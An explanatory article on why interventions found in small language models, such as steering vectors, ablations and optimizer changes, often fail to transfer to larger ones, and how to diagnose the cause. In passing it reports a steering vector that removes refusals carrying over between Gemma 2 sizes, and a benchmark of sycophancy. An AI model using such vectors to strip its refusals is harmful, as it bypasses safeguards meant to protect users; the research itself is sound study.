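# Diagnosing why an intervention derived from a small model fails in a large one

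## What a failed transfer can mean

Much research on how language models work internally starts with small models, because they are easier to run, retrain and analyse. A researcher works out how a small model produces some behaviour, then uses that explanation to design an *intervention*, a deliberate change to a model's activations (the numbers it computes while running), components, data or training settings. The researcher then tries the intervention on a model many times larger. Sometimes an intervention that worked in the small model does little or nothing in the large one, for at least four possible reasons. The explanation of the small model may have been wrong from the start, the large model may produce the behaviour in another way, the researcher may have applied the change at the wrong strength or in the wrong place, or other parts of the large model may have compensated for it.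 The failure alone does not show which of these happened.

### How a transformer works, and how to intervene on one

Almost every current language model is a transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part consists of attention heads, which move information between token positions. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and brings in a weighted mixture of their contents. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector instead of overwriting it, and researchers call this running total the *residual stream*.

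Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, write the computation of layer *l* as

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where h is the residual stream. (They leave out the steps that rescale the vector between parts.) Follow the additions back to the first layer and the stream at any depth turns out to be the original token vector plus the output of every head and MLP so far. This is why it makes sense to talk about one component's contribution, or to add a contribution from outside. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

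A *mechanism* is the set of internal components and steps by which a model produces a behaviour. One well-studied mechanism lets models continue repeated text. One attention head attends to the preceding token, and another, called an induction head, uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what came after it. Researchers also find that some concepts correspond roughly to directions in the residual stream, with a larger component along the direction indicating that the concept is more strongly present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

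Directions make *activation steering* possible. Researchers usually find a direction v by running the model on prompts that show a behaviour and prompts that do not, then subtracting the second average activation from the first. Steering replaces h with h + α·v/‖v‖ at some layer while the model runs, where the coefficient α sets the length of the added vector. The effect of a given α depends on its *relative strength*, which is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the stream at that layer. *Ablation* removes a component's normal output and replaces it with zero, its average, or its value on another input. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another, to test whether this also reproduces the behaviour. For each method, the researcher has to choose a *site*, which consists of a layer, a component and a token position.

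Interventions on training change the data, the learning rate, or weight decay (a steady pull of the model's weights towards zero), without intervening on the model as it runs. The two families are related, because a change to the weights can act as steering. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives a simple example, which adds the matrix b·aᵀ to the matrix that carries attention output o into the residual stream. This adds ⟨a, o⟩·b to the stream, which steers the model along b with a strength that varies with the input.

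### Objects, recipes and settings

People use "transfer" for three different things, and a failure means something different for each.

One can transfer the object itself, usually a direction. It can't be copied directly if the two models' residual streams differ in width, and they generally do. Gemma 2 has 2,304 numbers per token in its 2-billion-parameter version and 3,584 in its 9-billion one, so the direction has to be mapped from one to the other. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a linear map by least squares on 100,000 tokens, using the vectors with which each model scores possible next tokens. They then steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with mapped vectors from the 1- and 3-billion versions. In most cases, increasing the steering strength changed the behaviour much as it did with the large model's own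 vector. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted their map on the residual streams over ten million tokens, pairing layers at similar relative depth. A vector that removes refusals in the 2-billion Gemma had the same effect in the 9-billion one as a vector derived there, though each point on their curves averages only 15 responses. They leave open how large the gap in size can be, and doubt that anyone knows whether a vector from a 100-million-parameter model could steer a 70-billion one.

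In *native re-derivation*, the researcher instead repeats in the large model the whole procedure that produced the intervention in the small one. All that carries over from the small model is the researcher's belief that this procedure, in a model of this kind, finds something that controls the behaviour. The two mapping studies used native vectors as their standard of comparison.

The last possibility is that a setting, such as a coefficient or learning rate, fails to transfer. This can happen even when the object it applies to, such as a steering vector, transfers successfully. When Lee and colleagues steered GPT-2 models away from toxic text, they used a scaling factor of 20 for the small, medium and large versions and 4 for the extra-large one. Using 20 on the extra-large model would have applied the vector at five times the strength they chose.

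Experiments often mix these approaches. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) mapped directions into models of up to 70 billion parameters, but used data from each large model to choose the layer and strength anew. The direction was therefore an object transfer, while the layer and strength were natively re-derived. This distinction helps locate the cause of a failure. If a mapped vector fails where a native one works, the fault is probably in the map, but if the native one fails too, the cause lies elsewhere. A failed coefficient alone is very little evidence about the explanation.

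### Why anyone expects it to work

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that safety interventions should transfer reliably from small models to large ones, and they base a policy proposal on this. They want governments to require any lab that releases a frontier model to also release a small "analog" with 0.5% to 5% of the parameters. The analog would be trained on the same data and objectives, then trained further to imitate the large model. Outsiders would develop interventions on the analog, and labs would apply them to the frontier model. The paper gives two reasons to expect reliable transfer. First, it argues that models' internal representations grow more alike as models scale, so an intervention that acts on a representation in one model should act on its counterpart in another. Second, it argues that capabilities improve smoothly and predictably with size, so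 an intervention's effects should be predictable too.

The smoothness argument is the weaker of the two. A scaling curve averages over many predictions, so it can rise smoothly even when the mechanism behind one behaviour is replaced by a different one.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, holds that networks trained on different data, even images and text, converge toward one shared representation of the world. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual similarity scores rise with model size even when two representations have nothing in common. Many of these scores build on the squared size of the cross-covariance between the representations. For two independent random representations of n items, with widths d₁ and d₂, its expected value is d₁d₂/(n − 1), so wider models look more alike. Reporting the best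 match over all pairs of layers inflates the score again, because deeper models offer more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the correspondence between items to measure how high the scores get by chance, and corrected for it. Most of the convergence on global measures then disappeared. The representations still matched on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

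*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the local emphasis is a mistake. It compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks connecting all the items, and finds that models also agree increasingly on this global structure. But the agreement weakens as the distances are required to match more closely. So the two papers disagree about whether convergence is mainly local, but both find weaker agreement on distances. Both rely on comparisons between vision and language models, which differ much more than two sizes of one language model do, so neither rules out any particular transfer. Still, a steering vector's direction and length both depend on the model's geometry. Agreement on which items are related is a reason to look for the same concept in the larger model, but it doesn't guarantee that the same coefficient will work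 there.

Even within a family, models of different sizes don't always have similar geometry. Lee and colleagues found closely matching token geometry across sizes of GPT-2 and mostly across Llama 3, but low similarity across Gemma 2. Bello and colleagues still got their vectors to transfer within Gemma 2. These results don't contradict each other, because the first study looked at token vectors and the second at the residual stream. Raw similarity seems a poor guide to whether a fitted map will transfer a vector.

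Late in their paper, Upadhyay and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the analog may lack behaviours that appear only at frontier scale, and that research on transfer is young. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, starts from the opposite presumption. A study of one model has a sample size of one, so anyone who extends its findings to other models has to justify doing so and specify in what respect the mechanism is supposed to be the same. Trott proposes five such respects: the mechanism's function, its position in the network, when it develops during training, how it relates to other components, and the region of weight or activation space it occupies.

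Trott tested about the easiest case available, heads that attend to the preceding token, in the Pythia models. These models come in several sizes trained on the same data, and in versions that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting point for training. Trott used nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads appeared at about the same time in every model, near the thousandth training step, and training step alone accounted for 95% of the variance in the strength of the strongest such head. However, in the 14-million-parameter model the heads settled in layer 3 or layer 4 depending on the seed, and their positions agreed little across sizes. Trott measured where these heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so it is partly an assumption that they serve the same function in each model.

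An instruction such as "remove the second head in layer 3" therefore may not work on a model trained with a different seed, let alone one of a different size, while "find the heads that attend to the preceding token and remove those" might. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models share algorithms but encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the representations themselves converge. A recipe like the second instruction needs only weak universality to transfer, though what a researcher learns may still depend on the model family and the task. An object, such as a particular head, needs something closer to strong universality, for which Barez and colleagues judge the evidence to be more limited and more fragile.

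### What a failure refutes

Predicting that the intervention will change the large model's behaviour requires four assumptions beyond a correct explanation of the small model: the large model uses the same mechanism, the intervention's strength matches, its site matches, and nothing in the large model compensates for it.

If the large model's behaviour does not change, we can conclude only that at least one of the five conditions is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in general in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge. Because we cannot test hypotheses in isolation, a failed prediction leaves open which of them to give up, a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls holist underdetermination.

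A failed transfer is only weak evidence against the explanation unless the other four conditions have been checked. Suppose a researcher gives each of the five conditions an independent 80% chance of being true, and the intervention works if all five hold and fails otherwise. It then has about a 33% chance of working, and a failure lowers the probability that the explanation is right from 80% to about 70%. If the researcher had first established the other four conditions, the same failure would lower that probability from 80% to zero.

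A researcher attached to an explanation can always respond to a failed transfer by saying that the intervention was too weak or the layer slightly off. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), on neural networks as models of the brain, describes how scientists can hold a theory's core fixed and blame every failure on the auxiliary hypotheses around it. This can be sensible, since young theories need protection, but blaming the strength or the layer is reasonable only if the researcher also offers a measurement that could show that claim to be wrong.

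### Why success settles less than it seems to

Usually, the evidence for the explanation is that the intervention worked in the small model. Wang and Veitch tested how strong such evidence is for the claim that truthfulness is located in particular attention heads. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Following earlier work, they trained a simple classifier on each head's output to separate true answers from false ones, then steered the model at the 16 heads where the classifier did best. The answers became more truthful and stayed informative. Steering at 16 random heads, over 16 random draws, did clearly worse (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Many researchers would stop here and report that they had found the location of truthfulness.

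Wang and Veitch then asked what the best possible edit at each site would achieve. They trained the weight change described earlier on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers, confining it to the chosen heads. At the 16 selected heads, it did about as well as training without that restriction. At random heads, it often did just as well. They then tested 24 random heads one at a time and found five that each matched the unrestricted result, though none of the five had scored well with the classifier. The random heads could influence truthfulness, but had looked useless earlier because the vectors for them were poor.

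This is one behaviour in one model, and a trained edit is a more powerful tool than a difference of averages. The selected heads also kept a slight edge on multiple-choice scoring. Even so, the result weakens the inference from "editing here works" to "the behaviour is located here". *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already objected that a successful edit doesn't show that editing that component was necessary, or even the best choice. Later results have been mixed. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained corrections into models from five families, once only in the layers that an analysis had singled out and once without that limit. Its verdict on localised editing across all five is "neither miracle nor mirage". In the Qwen model, the confined version trained 3.3 million parameters against 15 million, did slightly worse on the main measure (0.225 against 0.205, where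 lower is better) and disturbed other behaviour less.

An intervention can work in the small model for a reason other than the one its author gives. In that case, the author's explanation was never a good reason to expect the intervention to work in the large model, so its failure there is not surprising.

### Where the chain breaks

To get any further, one has to look between the intervention and the behaviour. An explanation implies a causal chain:

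intervention → mediator → downstream components → behaviour

The *mediator* is the internal variable through which the intervention is supposed to act. For a refusal vector it might be the extent of the residual stream along a "this request is harmful" direction; later layers pick that up, and the model declines. For small changes, the effect on the behaviour is roughly

Δy ≈ s · [a·(b + r) + o]

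Here s is the strength of the intervention, a is how far the mediator moves per unit of strength, and b is the mediator's effect on the behaviour through the expected downstream components. The term r covers the reactions of the rest of the model, and o is whatever the intervention does through routes that bypass the mediator.

If the small-model explanation was wrong, b was close to zero even in the small model, and o produced the change in behaviour there. The mediator changes in both models, but the behaviour changes only in the small one. Testing the intervention in other models of the small size, such as copies retrained with new seeds (a *same-size control*), can expose this before the large model is tested.

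If the mechanism differs at the larger size, b is substantial in the small model and near zero in the large one. The link between mediator and behaviour is again the one that fails, but only in the large model. That model may lack the mediator entirely, or have it but not use it for this behaviour.

If the intervention is too weak or applied at the wrong site, the first link breaks because the product s·a is too small and the mediator hardly moves. Too strong an intervention is also a mismatch. The approximation stops holding, and the model may produce nonsense instead of the intended behaviour.

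With *compensation*, the mediator moves, the expected components respond, and the effect fades before it reaches the output. In *self-repair*, later components change their output after an ablation and restore part of what was lost, so r is negative and cancels some or all of b. *Redundancy*, where several components do the same job at once, is harder to classify because no component has to react to the ablation. The remaining copies are enough, so removing one gives a small b even though the researcher was right about what that component does. A single ablation gives the same result here as it would for a mechanism that has changed with scale, so telling the two apart requires removing several components together.

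## Checking that there is a failure to explain

The claim that an intervention failed to transfer is based on comparing its effect on behaviour in the small model with its effect in the large one. Either result can be misleading. The large model may have had little room to improve, or a badly tuned baseline may have inflated the gain in the small one. The two models may also differ in much more than size, and the same measurement may mean different things in each. A researcher who overlooks these possibilities can spend months looking for a change in mechanism that never happened. Most of the checks take little effort, so they should come first.

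### Room to improve

Suppose an intervention halves a model's errors, and a researcher tests the model on 500 questions with the intervention and another 500 without. In a small model that errs 40% of the time, the drop to 20% is about seven standard errors. In a large model that errs 4% of the time, the drop to 2% is less than two standard errors, so the researcher will probably report no significant effect, even though the intervention halved the errors there too.

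Something similar happens with small models that work as agents, calling software tools and reading the results. When a call fails, the program running the agent usually adds the failed call and its error message to the prompt. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that this made all six models tested, from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, more likely to write the same call again. Most of the effect comes from having the text of the call in the prompt, so Gumaan replaced that text with a short description of the error. This cut the share of items on which the most likely continuation was an exact repeat from 43% to zero in the 135-million-parameter version of SmolLM2, and from 27% to zero in the 1.7-billion version. In Llama 3.2 1B the share was already zero, so by this measure the description has no effect on that model.

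But the remedy did work in Llama. The failed call's log-probability rose by 12.4 after the standard record of the failure, but by only 5.5 after the description. Exact repetition is an all-or-nothing measure, so it can reach its floor long before the tendency to repeat the call disappears.

In SmolLM2, the problem gets milder as the models grow. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but that estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model is left out, and Gumaan reports it mainly to argue against trusting it. Finding out whether a 70-billion-parameter model has the problem requires measuring that model without any intervention.

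If the large model turns out to have little room left to improve, it is better to find one set of questions that leaves both models room than to find harder questions for the large model alone. Giving the models different questions would make the comparison worse by mixing up size with difficulty. Gumaan avoided this problem by testing every model on identical failed calls, because larger models' own mistakes are rarer and harder.

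The room for improvement also depends on what the intervention has to beat. Kurzeja and coauthors at Google DeepMind used BiDPO, a method that trains a steering vector so that adding it makes correct answers more likely and subtracting it makes them less likely. On one version of Gemini 1.5, the vectors raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by more than 10%. On the next version, they did not beat prompting, and the team ended the project.

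The vector still worked on this test. Its gain over the unsteered model was 16 points on the first version and 17.6 on the second, where it reached 92.6%. But putting 256 example questions in the prompt, which had added only about 4 points on the first version, brought the score to 95% on the second. Some of the vector's other benefits did disappear, including an improvement in free-form answers. These were two versions of a model, not two sizes, but the same thing can happen with size. An intervention that does no better than prompting may still have an effect, and only the lack of any effect calls for an explanation in terms of mechanisms.

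### A weak baseline in the small model

With Gemini, the alternative got stronger in the newer model. The alternative can also be too weak in the small model, which makes the intervention's gain there look larger than it is.

The best evidence comes from optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes during training. AdamW has long been the standard, and many papers have proposed replacements that supposedly train models up to twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models of 130, 300 and 520 million parameters, and tested a few of them on models of up to 1.2 billion. The models were trained on one to eight times the data that a common rule recommends (about 20 tokens per parameter). The paper defined speedup as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same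 loss, divided by the amount the new optimizer had used.

Most of the work went into tuning. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time over a grid, kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and went round again until nothing improved. They did this for six combinations of size and data, which showed them which settings have a best value that moves with scale. They retuned only those in six more combinations. For 1.2 billion parameters they fitted a formula to the twelve smaller cases,

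h(N, D) = α·N^(−A)·D^(−B) + β

where h is the best value of a setting, N the number of parameters and D the amount of data. A full search for AdamW at the largest size improved on the formula's settings by no more than 0.003.

Tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe for a 100-million-parameter model made training up to twice as fast, as much as was claimed for most of the new optimizers. Against a well-tuned AdamW, none of those optimizers gave a speedup of more than 1.4 times. So if someone reports a twofold speedup in a small model and finds 1.4 times in a larger one, the difference may come from a poorly tuned baseline in the small model rather than a failure of the intervention.

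The remaining speedup did shrink, from 1.4 times at the smallest size to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where it no longer improved benchmark scores. This looks more like a real transfer failure, but it is disputed. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), Qiu, Chen and colleagues kept a speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters for three of the new optimizers, including Muon, one of the strongest. They did this by adjusting the learning rate and weight decay to the model's width. With the wrong adjustment, the speedup quickly vanished.

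Qiu and colleagues also show how easily such figures go wrong. If loss falls as a power of compute, L ∝ C^(−α), then

dC/C = −(1/α)·dL/L

and with α around 0.05, a 2% difference in loss becomes a 40% difference in estimated compute. By the same formula, the whole distance between 1.4 and 1.1 is little more than 1% of the loss. The full search at 1.2 billion parameters by Wen and colleagues would have caught an error that large in AdamW's settings, but they didn't repeat it for Muon.

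Poor tuning can even reverse the trend with size. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) compares constant weight decay with a version of Muon whose weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls. When both methods used the same settings, the new version was better by 0.035 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This was equivalent to using 1.52 times the compute. Tuning the learning rate and weight decay separately for each method reduced the gap to 0.0026, equivalent to 1.03 times the compute. About 90% of the gain had come from the shared settings, which applied too much decay for both methods but hurt constant decay more.

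Xin repeated the comparison at larger sizes with a simpler search. As the number of active parameters (those the model uses for any one token) rose from 1.9 to 15 million, the untuned gap shrank from 0.035 to 0.024, while the tuned gap grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051. Anyone using the shared settings would have concluded that the benefit fades in larger models, and might have tried to explain why.

These models are tiny, and the growth is much less certain than the finding that most of the gain disappeared at the smallest size. At that size, the new version did better with all four random seeds after tuning. The two larger sizes had one seed each, and some of the best settings fell outside the range Xin tested. Using settings predicted from the smaller models would also have worsened the result at the largest size by 0.0014 to 0.0020, a large share of the 0.0051 gap. So the baseline needs as much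 tuning as the intervention, repeated at every size.

### Models that differ in more than size

Open models of different sizes often come from different developers or generations, so they also differ in training data, training procedure and attention design. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) show how much these differences can matter in *Steering off Course*, which tested three steering methods on many more models than the original studies used.

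The first, DoLa, compares next-token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier one and favours tokens whose probability rose. It is based on the theory that factual knowledge builds up through the later layers. The other two are meant to make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. Function vectors add the average output of selected attention heads to the residual stream. Task vectors replace the stream at one layer with its value from a prompt that contained examples. Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on 10 models and the two vector methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

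DoLa raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 0.26 to 0.32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1. It made no difference in the 7-billion Llama 2 (0.29 both times) and lowered accuracy from 0.37 to 0.34 in the 70-billion Llama 2. The gain therefore disappeared between two models of the same size. Without the 7-billion Llama 2 result, one could mistakenly attribute its disappearance to the tenfold increase in size.

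Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, so size seems, if anything, to have helped them. Further training to follow instructions improved the average results of function vectors but worsened those of task vectors, so comparing a small model without this training to a large chat model changes both size and training.

Da Silva and colleagues checked whether architectural differences, such as the number of layers and heads, the vocabulary size and the type of attention, explained the pattern. They found none that did, although Gemma 2 9B, which learned partly by imitating another model, behaved oddly. They acknowledge that the models all had different data and training, and that they lacked the resources for controlled experiments. They conclude that all three methods rest on flawed assumptions. They have direct evidence for DoLa, because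 the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers start to rise at the same layer. The case is weaker for function vectors. With default settings, function vectors reached 90% of the model's five-example accuracy in only 20% of model-task combinations. Searching over the number of heads and the intervention's strength raised that to 52%, so many of the failures were due to the default settings.

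The cleanest remedy is a *scale ladder*, a series of models of increasing size that are otherwise as similar as possible. If none exists, a second small model of similar size from another family at least shows how much the family matters. In Gumaan's experiments, going from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters within SmolLM2 reduced the rise in the failed call's log-probability by 10. Two Qwen models from different generations, with 0.5 and 0.6 billion parameters, differed by 7.6 in that rise.

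### Measures that change with size

Even on a proper ladder, the same number may mean different things at the two ends. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained models from scratch on artificial worlds made of numerical variables. In the test worlds, raising X raises Y, but a hidden factor makes them move in opposite directions in passive observations. Before each question, the model saw a few records from its world. In one version of the training, or arm, these came only from experiments that set X to a chosen value, while the other arm also included passive observations. Xun asked for Y at five values of X, fitted a slope to the answers and divided it by the true slope. A ratio of 1 is correct, 0 means the model does not respond to X, and a negative ratio means it has the direction backwards.

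| Records seen | Parameters | Correct direction | Flat | Reversed | Mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments only | 25 million | 41 of 50 | 5 | 4 | +0.418 |
| Mixed | 25 million | 18 of 50 | 13 | 19 | −0.092 |
| Experiments only | 0.93 billion | 14 of 50 | 33 | 3 | +0.072 |
| Mixed | 0.93 billion | 12 of 44 | 18 | 14 | +0.008 |

Measured by reversals, passive observations did almost as much harm in the large model as in the small one. The reversal rate was 38% in the mixed arm against 8% in the experiments-only arm in the small model, and 32% against 6% in the large one. The difference in mean ratio between the arms fell eightfold, from 0.51 to 0.064, but this can't show that observations matter less at scale, because the large model responded more weakly in both arms. Ignoring sign, the average ratio fell by a factor of 4.4 in the experiments-only arm, more than the factor of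 2.3 in the mixed arm, even though the experiments-only arm contained no observations.

A general weakening can also change the number of reversals, because it pushes more worlds below a slope of 0.05, where they count as flat. Among the worlds that weren't flat, the mixed arm reversed 51% at the small size and 54% at the large one, compared with 9% and 18% with experiments only. The contrast therefore remains, though the 18% is based on 17 worlds. The reversals may not be the same phenomenon at both sizes, because retraining the small model with a new seed reversed mostly the same worlds, while the overlap between the two sizes was about what chance would produce. Xun also halved the learning rate for the larger model and kept the number of training steps the same, and leaves the cause of the weakening open.

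A *scale-free measure* is one that stays the same when all of a model's responses shrink by the same factor. Signs, rankings and ratios have this property. Raw slopes don't, and neither do raw steering coefficients. For most interventions a convenient choice is

T = (y_int − y₀) / (y_ref − y₀)

where y₀ is the behaviour without the intervention, y_int the behaviour with it, and y_ref the behaviour under some other method that is known to work in the same model, such as prompting or fine-tuning. If y_ref is close to y₀, the ratio becomes unstable, which is a sign that there was little room to improve.

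### Calling an effect absent

The reference method also serves as a *positive control*, an intervention that should work whether or not the explanation under test is right. If fine-tuning the large model on the behaviour doesn't change the measurement either, the test is probably faulty. Da Silva and colleagues reproduced DoLa's gain on the original Llama 1, which shows that their code could detect one. They also found that the original study had skipped a normalising step, and that correcting this lowered one of the study's scores from 0.64 to 0.52. But a control in a 7-billion-parameter model can't show that the test works at 70 billion, so the large model needs its own control.

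If the control works and the intervention doesn't, the experiment may still have been too small to detect the intervention's effect, so a non-significant result is not evidence that there is none. Equivalence testing checks whether any effect is too small to matter. The researcher chooses in advance the smallest effect that would matter, δ, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true effect is at least that large. At the usual 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

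This takes more data than people expect. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) revisits a comparison of two training methods with two runs each, whose average scores differed by less than 0.006. Given the variation between runs, two runs per method would establish equivalence within 0.01 only about 3% of the time. An 80% chance would take twelve runs per method, even if the methods were truly identical. More test questions can't make up for too few runs, because they don't reduce the variation between runs.

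An intervention on one released model is easier to test, since the claim concerns that model and the prompts are the sample. If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of showing that it lies within ±δ takes roughly

n ≈ 17·σ²/δ²

independent prompts per condition, where σ² is the variance of a single response. For a yes-or-no behaviour that occurs half the time and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is about 1,700. Using the same prompts in both conditions usually reduces the number. The Gemini team had 256 validation questions and found that it could only detect gains of about 10% or more.

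*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) illustrates the difference between an absent effect and an undetected one. It examines possible distortions in a benchmark of sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with the user. One distortion shifted Qwen2.5-3B's results by 19 percentage points. In Qwen3-4B, with free-form answers to 196 items, the shift was 0.7 points and the test placed it within ±4.5 points, so the paper calls it a confirmed null. The multiple-choice version had fewer items and a margin of ±15.2 points, so the paper leaves that result unresolved, although many researchers would have reported it as no effect.

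In a very large sample, even a trivially small effect can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) has more than 11,000 paired trials, so it reports the smallest margin that the data can show the effect falls within. Readers can then judge whether that margin is small enough.

In a transfer experiment, the small model's effect can set the margin for failure. For example, the intervention might count as failing if its effect in the large model, on a scale-free measure, is less than a quarter of its effect in the small one. If the confidence interval for the large model's effect lies entirely below that margin, there is a failure to explain. If the interval still includes the small model's full effect, the experiment hasn't yet shown that anything failed.

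## When the small-model explanation was wrong

Once a researcher has established that the transfer failed, the first cause to check is a wrong explanation of the small model, because checking it doesn't require the large model. The explanation may hold only for one training run, or only for the prompts the researcher used. It may also be wrong about why the intervention worked.

### The same-size control

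A same-size control tests the intervention on other models of the small model's size. Ideally these are copies retrained on the same data with new random seeds, but if that isn't possible, a small model from another family can be used. If the intervention fails there too, scale isn't needed to explain why it failed in the large model. The explanation may still be true of the original small model, but transferring the intervention assumed that it was true of other models too.

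Like DoLa, steering vectors can work much better in one small model than in another. *Predictive Memory Localization* (Jing, Tian and colleagues, 2026) built steering vectors for individual benchmark questions and counted how often a vector shifted the model's preference between two answers by more than a threshold set using random vectors. Its strongest method passed the threshold on 13% of questions in Qwen3 1.7B and 32% in Qwen3.5 2B, even though the relative strength was matched. Random vectors passed it on 9% in both models.

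The large model is a single training run, so it matters how often the intervention works across training runs at the small size. If it works in 60% of retrained small models, it has a 40% chance of failing in the large model even if size makes no difference. Success in a handful of retrained models doesn't rule out such a low rate. If the intervention works in a share p of them, the chance that it works in all n tested is pⁿ, so five successes out of five exclude (at the 5% level) only values of p below about 0.55. Excluding everything below 0.8 requires fourteen successes out of fourteen.

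The researcher should re-derive the intervention in each retrained copy, because retraining changes which head does what and which directions encode which concepts. For components such as heads, the researcher should also try the original intervention unchanged. If only the re-derived version works, the explanation correctly described what the component does, and its only mistake was treating the component's location as fixed.

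Trott found the Pythia heads that attend to the preceding token in different layers depending on the seed, but their timing is much more consistent. The curves of their attention to that token over training correlate at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes, though in larger models attention rises earlier and more steeply and peaks higher. An explanation about timing therefore holds across seeds and, with small corrections, across a roughly thirtyfold increase in size.

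Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, studied attention heads of every kind in 50 retrained copies of each of their two-, four- and eight-layer designs and five of each GPT-2 Small design. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each other copy, then averaged the cosine similarities. In one eight-layer model this score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, and allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. Middle-layer heads were the least stable, especially in deeper models and with longer prompts. In the later layers, the unstable heads also mattered more to the model than their neighbours did.

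Training with weight decay made the heads considerably more stable, and the residual stream varied much less than the heads. An explanation that names a middle-layer head therefore needs the same-size control most, and a direction in the residual stream is probably a safer basis for an intervention. However, Bali and colleagues, like Trott, compared only where heads attend, and two copies could attend differently while computing the same thing.

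### Explanations that fit only their prompts

Researchers often describe a mechanism as a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that reproduces a behaviour when they ablate everything else. They score its faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, C is the circuit, G the full model, and ∅ the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, but only on the prompts used for the test.

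Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four simple tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter but not the rule for the right answer. They found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 Small and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, leaving out tasks that a model did badly, and tested each circuit on the other variants. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction in 86, and in neither in 7. One task lists objects and the boxes they are in, then asks what a certain box contains. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. If a researcher tests an intervention on such a circuit with short lists in the small model and long lists in the large one, the intervention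 may well fail in the large model for a reason that long lists would have exposed in the small one.

High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues also searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using an even mixture of arithmetic and box questions. This combined circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for the separate circuits. All but 2% of its connections belonged to one or both of the separate circuits, and the arithmetic circuit alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so the combined circuit was two mechanisms merged into one.

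Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that different circuits can also reflect a single mechanism. They had five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a word from an earlier occurrence of the same sequence, and varied only how common the words were. They extracted three circuits for each of five word sets in each model, 75 in all, using an algorithm that removes connections as long as the output hardly changes. In the largest model, the three circuits for equally common words shared only 21% to 27% of the connections, yet each did about as well on another run's test questions as on its own. When several connections can do the same job, the one the algorithm keeps depends on small chance differences.

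Makou and colleagues then started from the connections common to all five word sets and added those that appeared for only one set. The added connections improved accuracy on the other word sets by 81% to 97% as much as on the set they came from, so they weren't specialised. Swapping the residual stream at the final position between word sets also worked as well as swapping it within one.

To check that these tests could detect separate mechanisms, they trained tiny transformers on a task where the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablating attention heads in the later layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating MLPs did the reverse. This time, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

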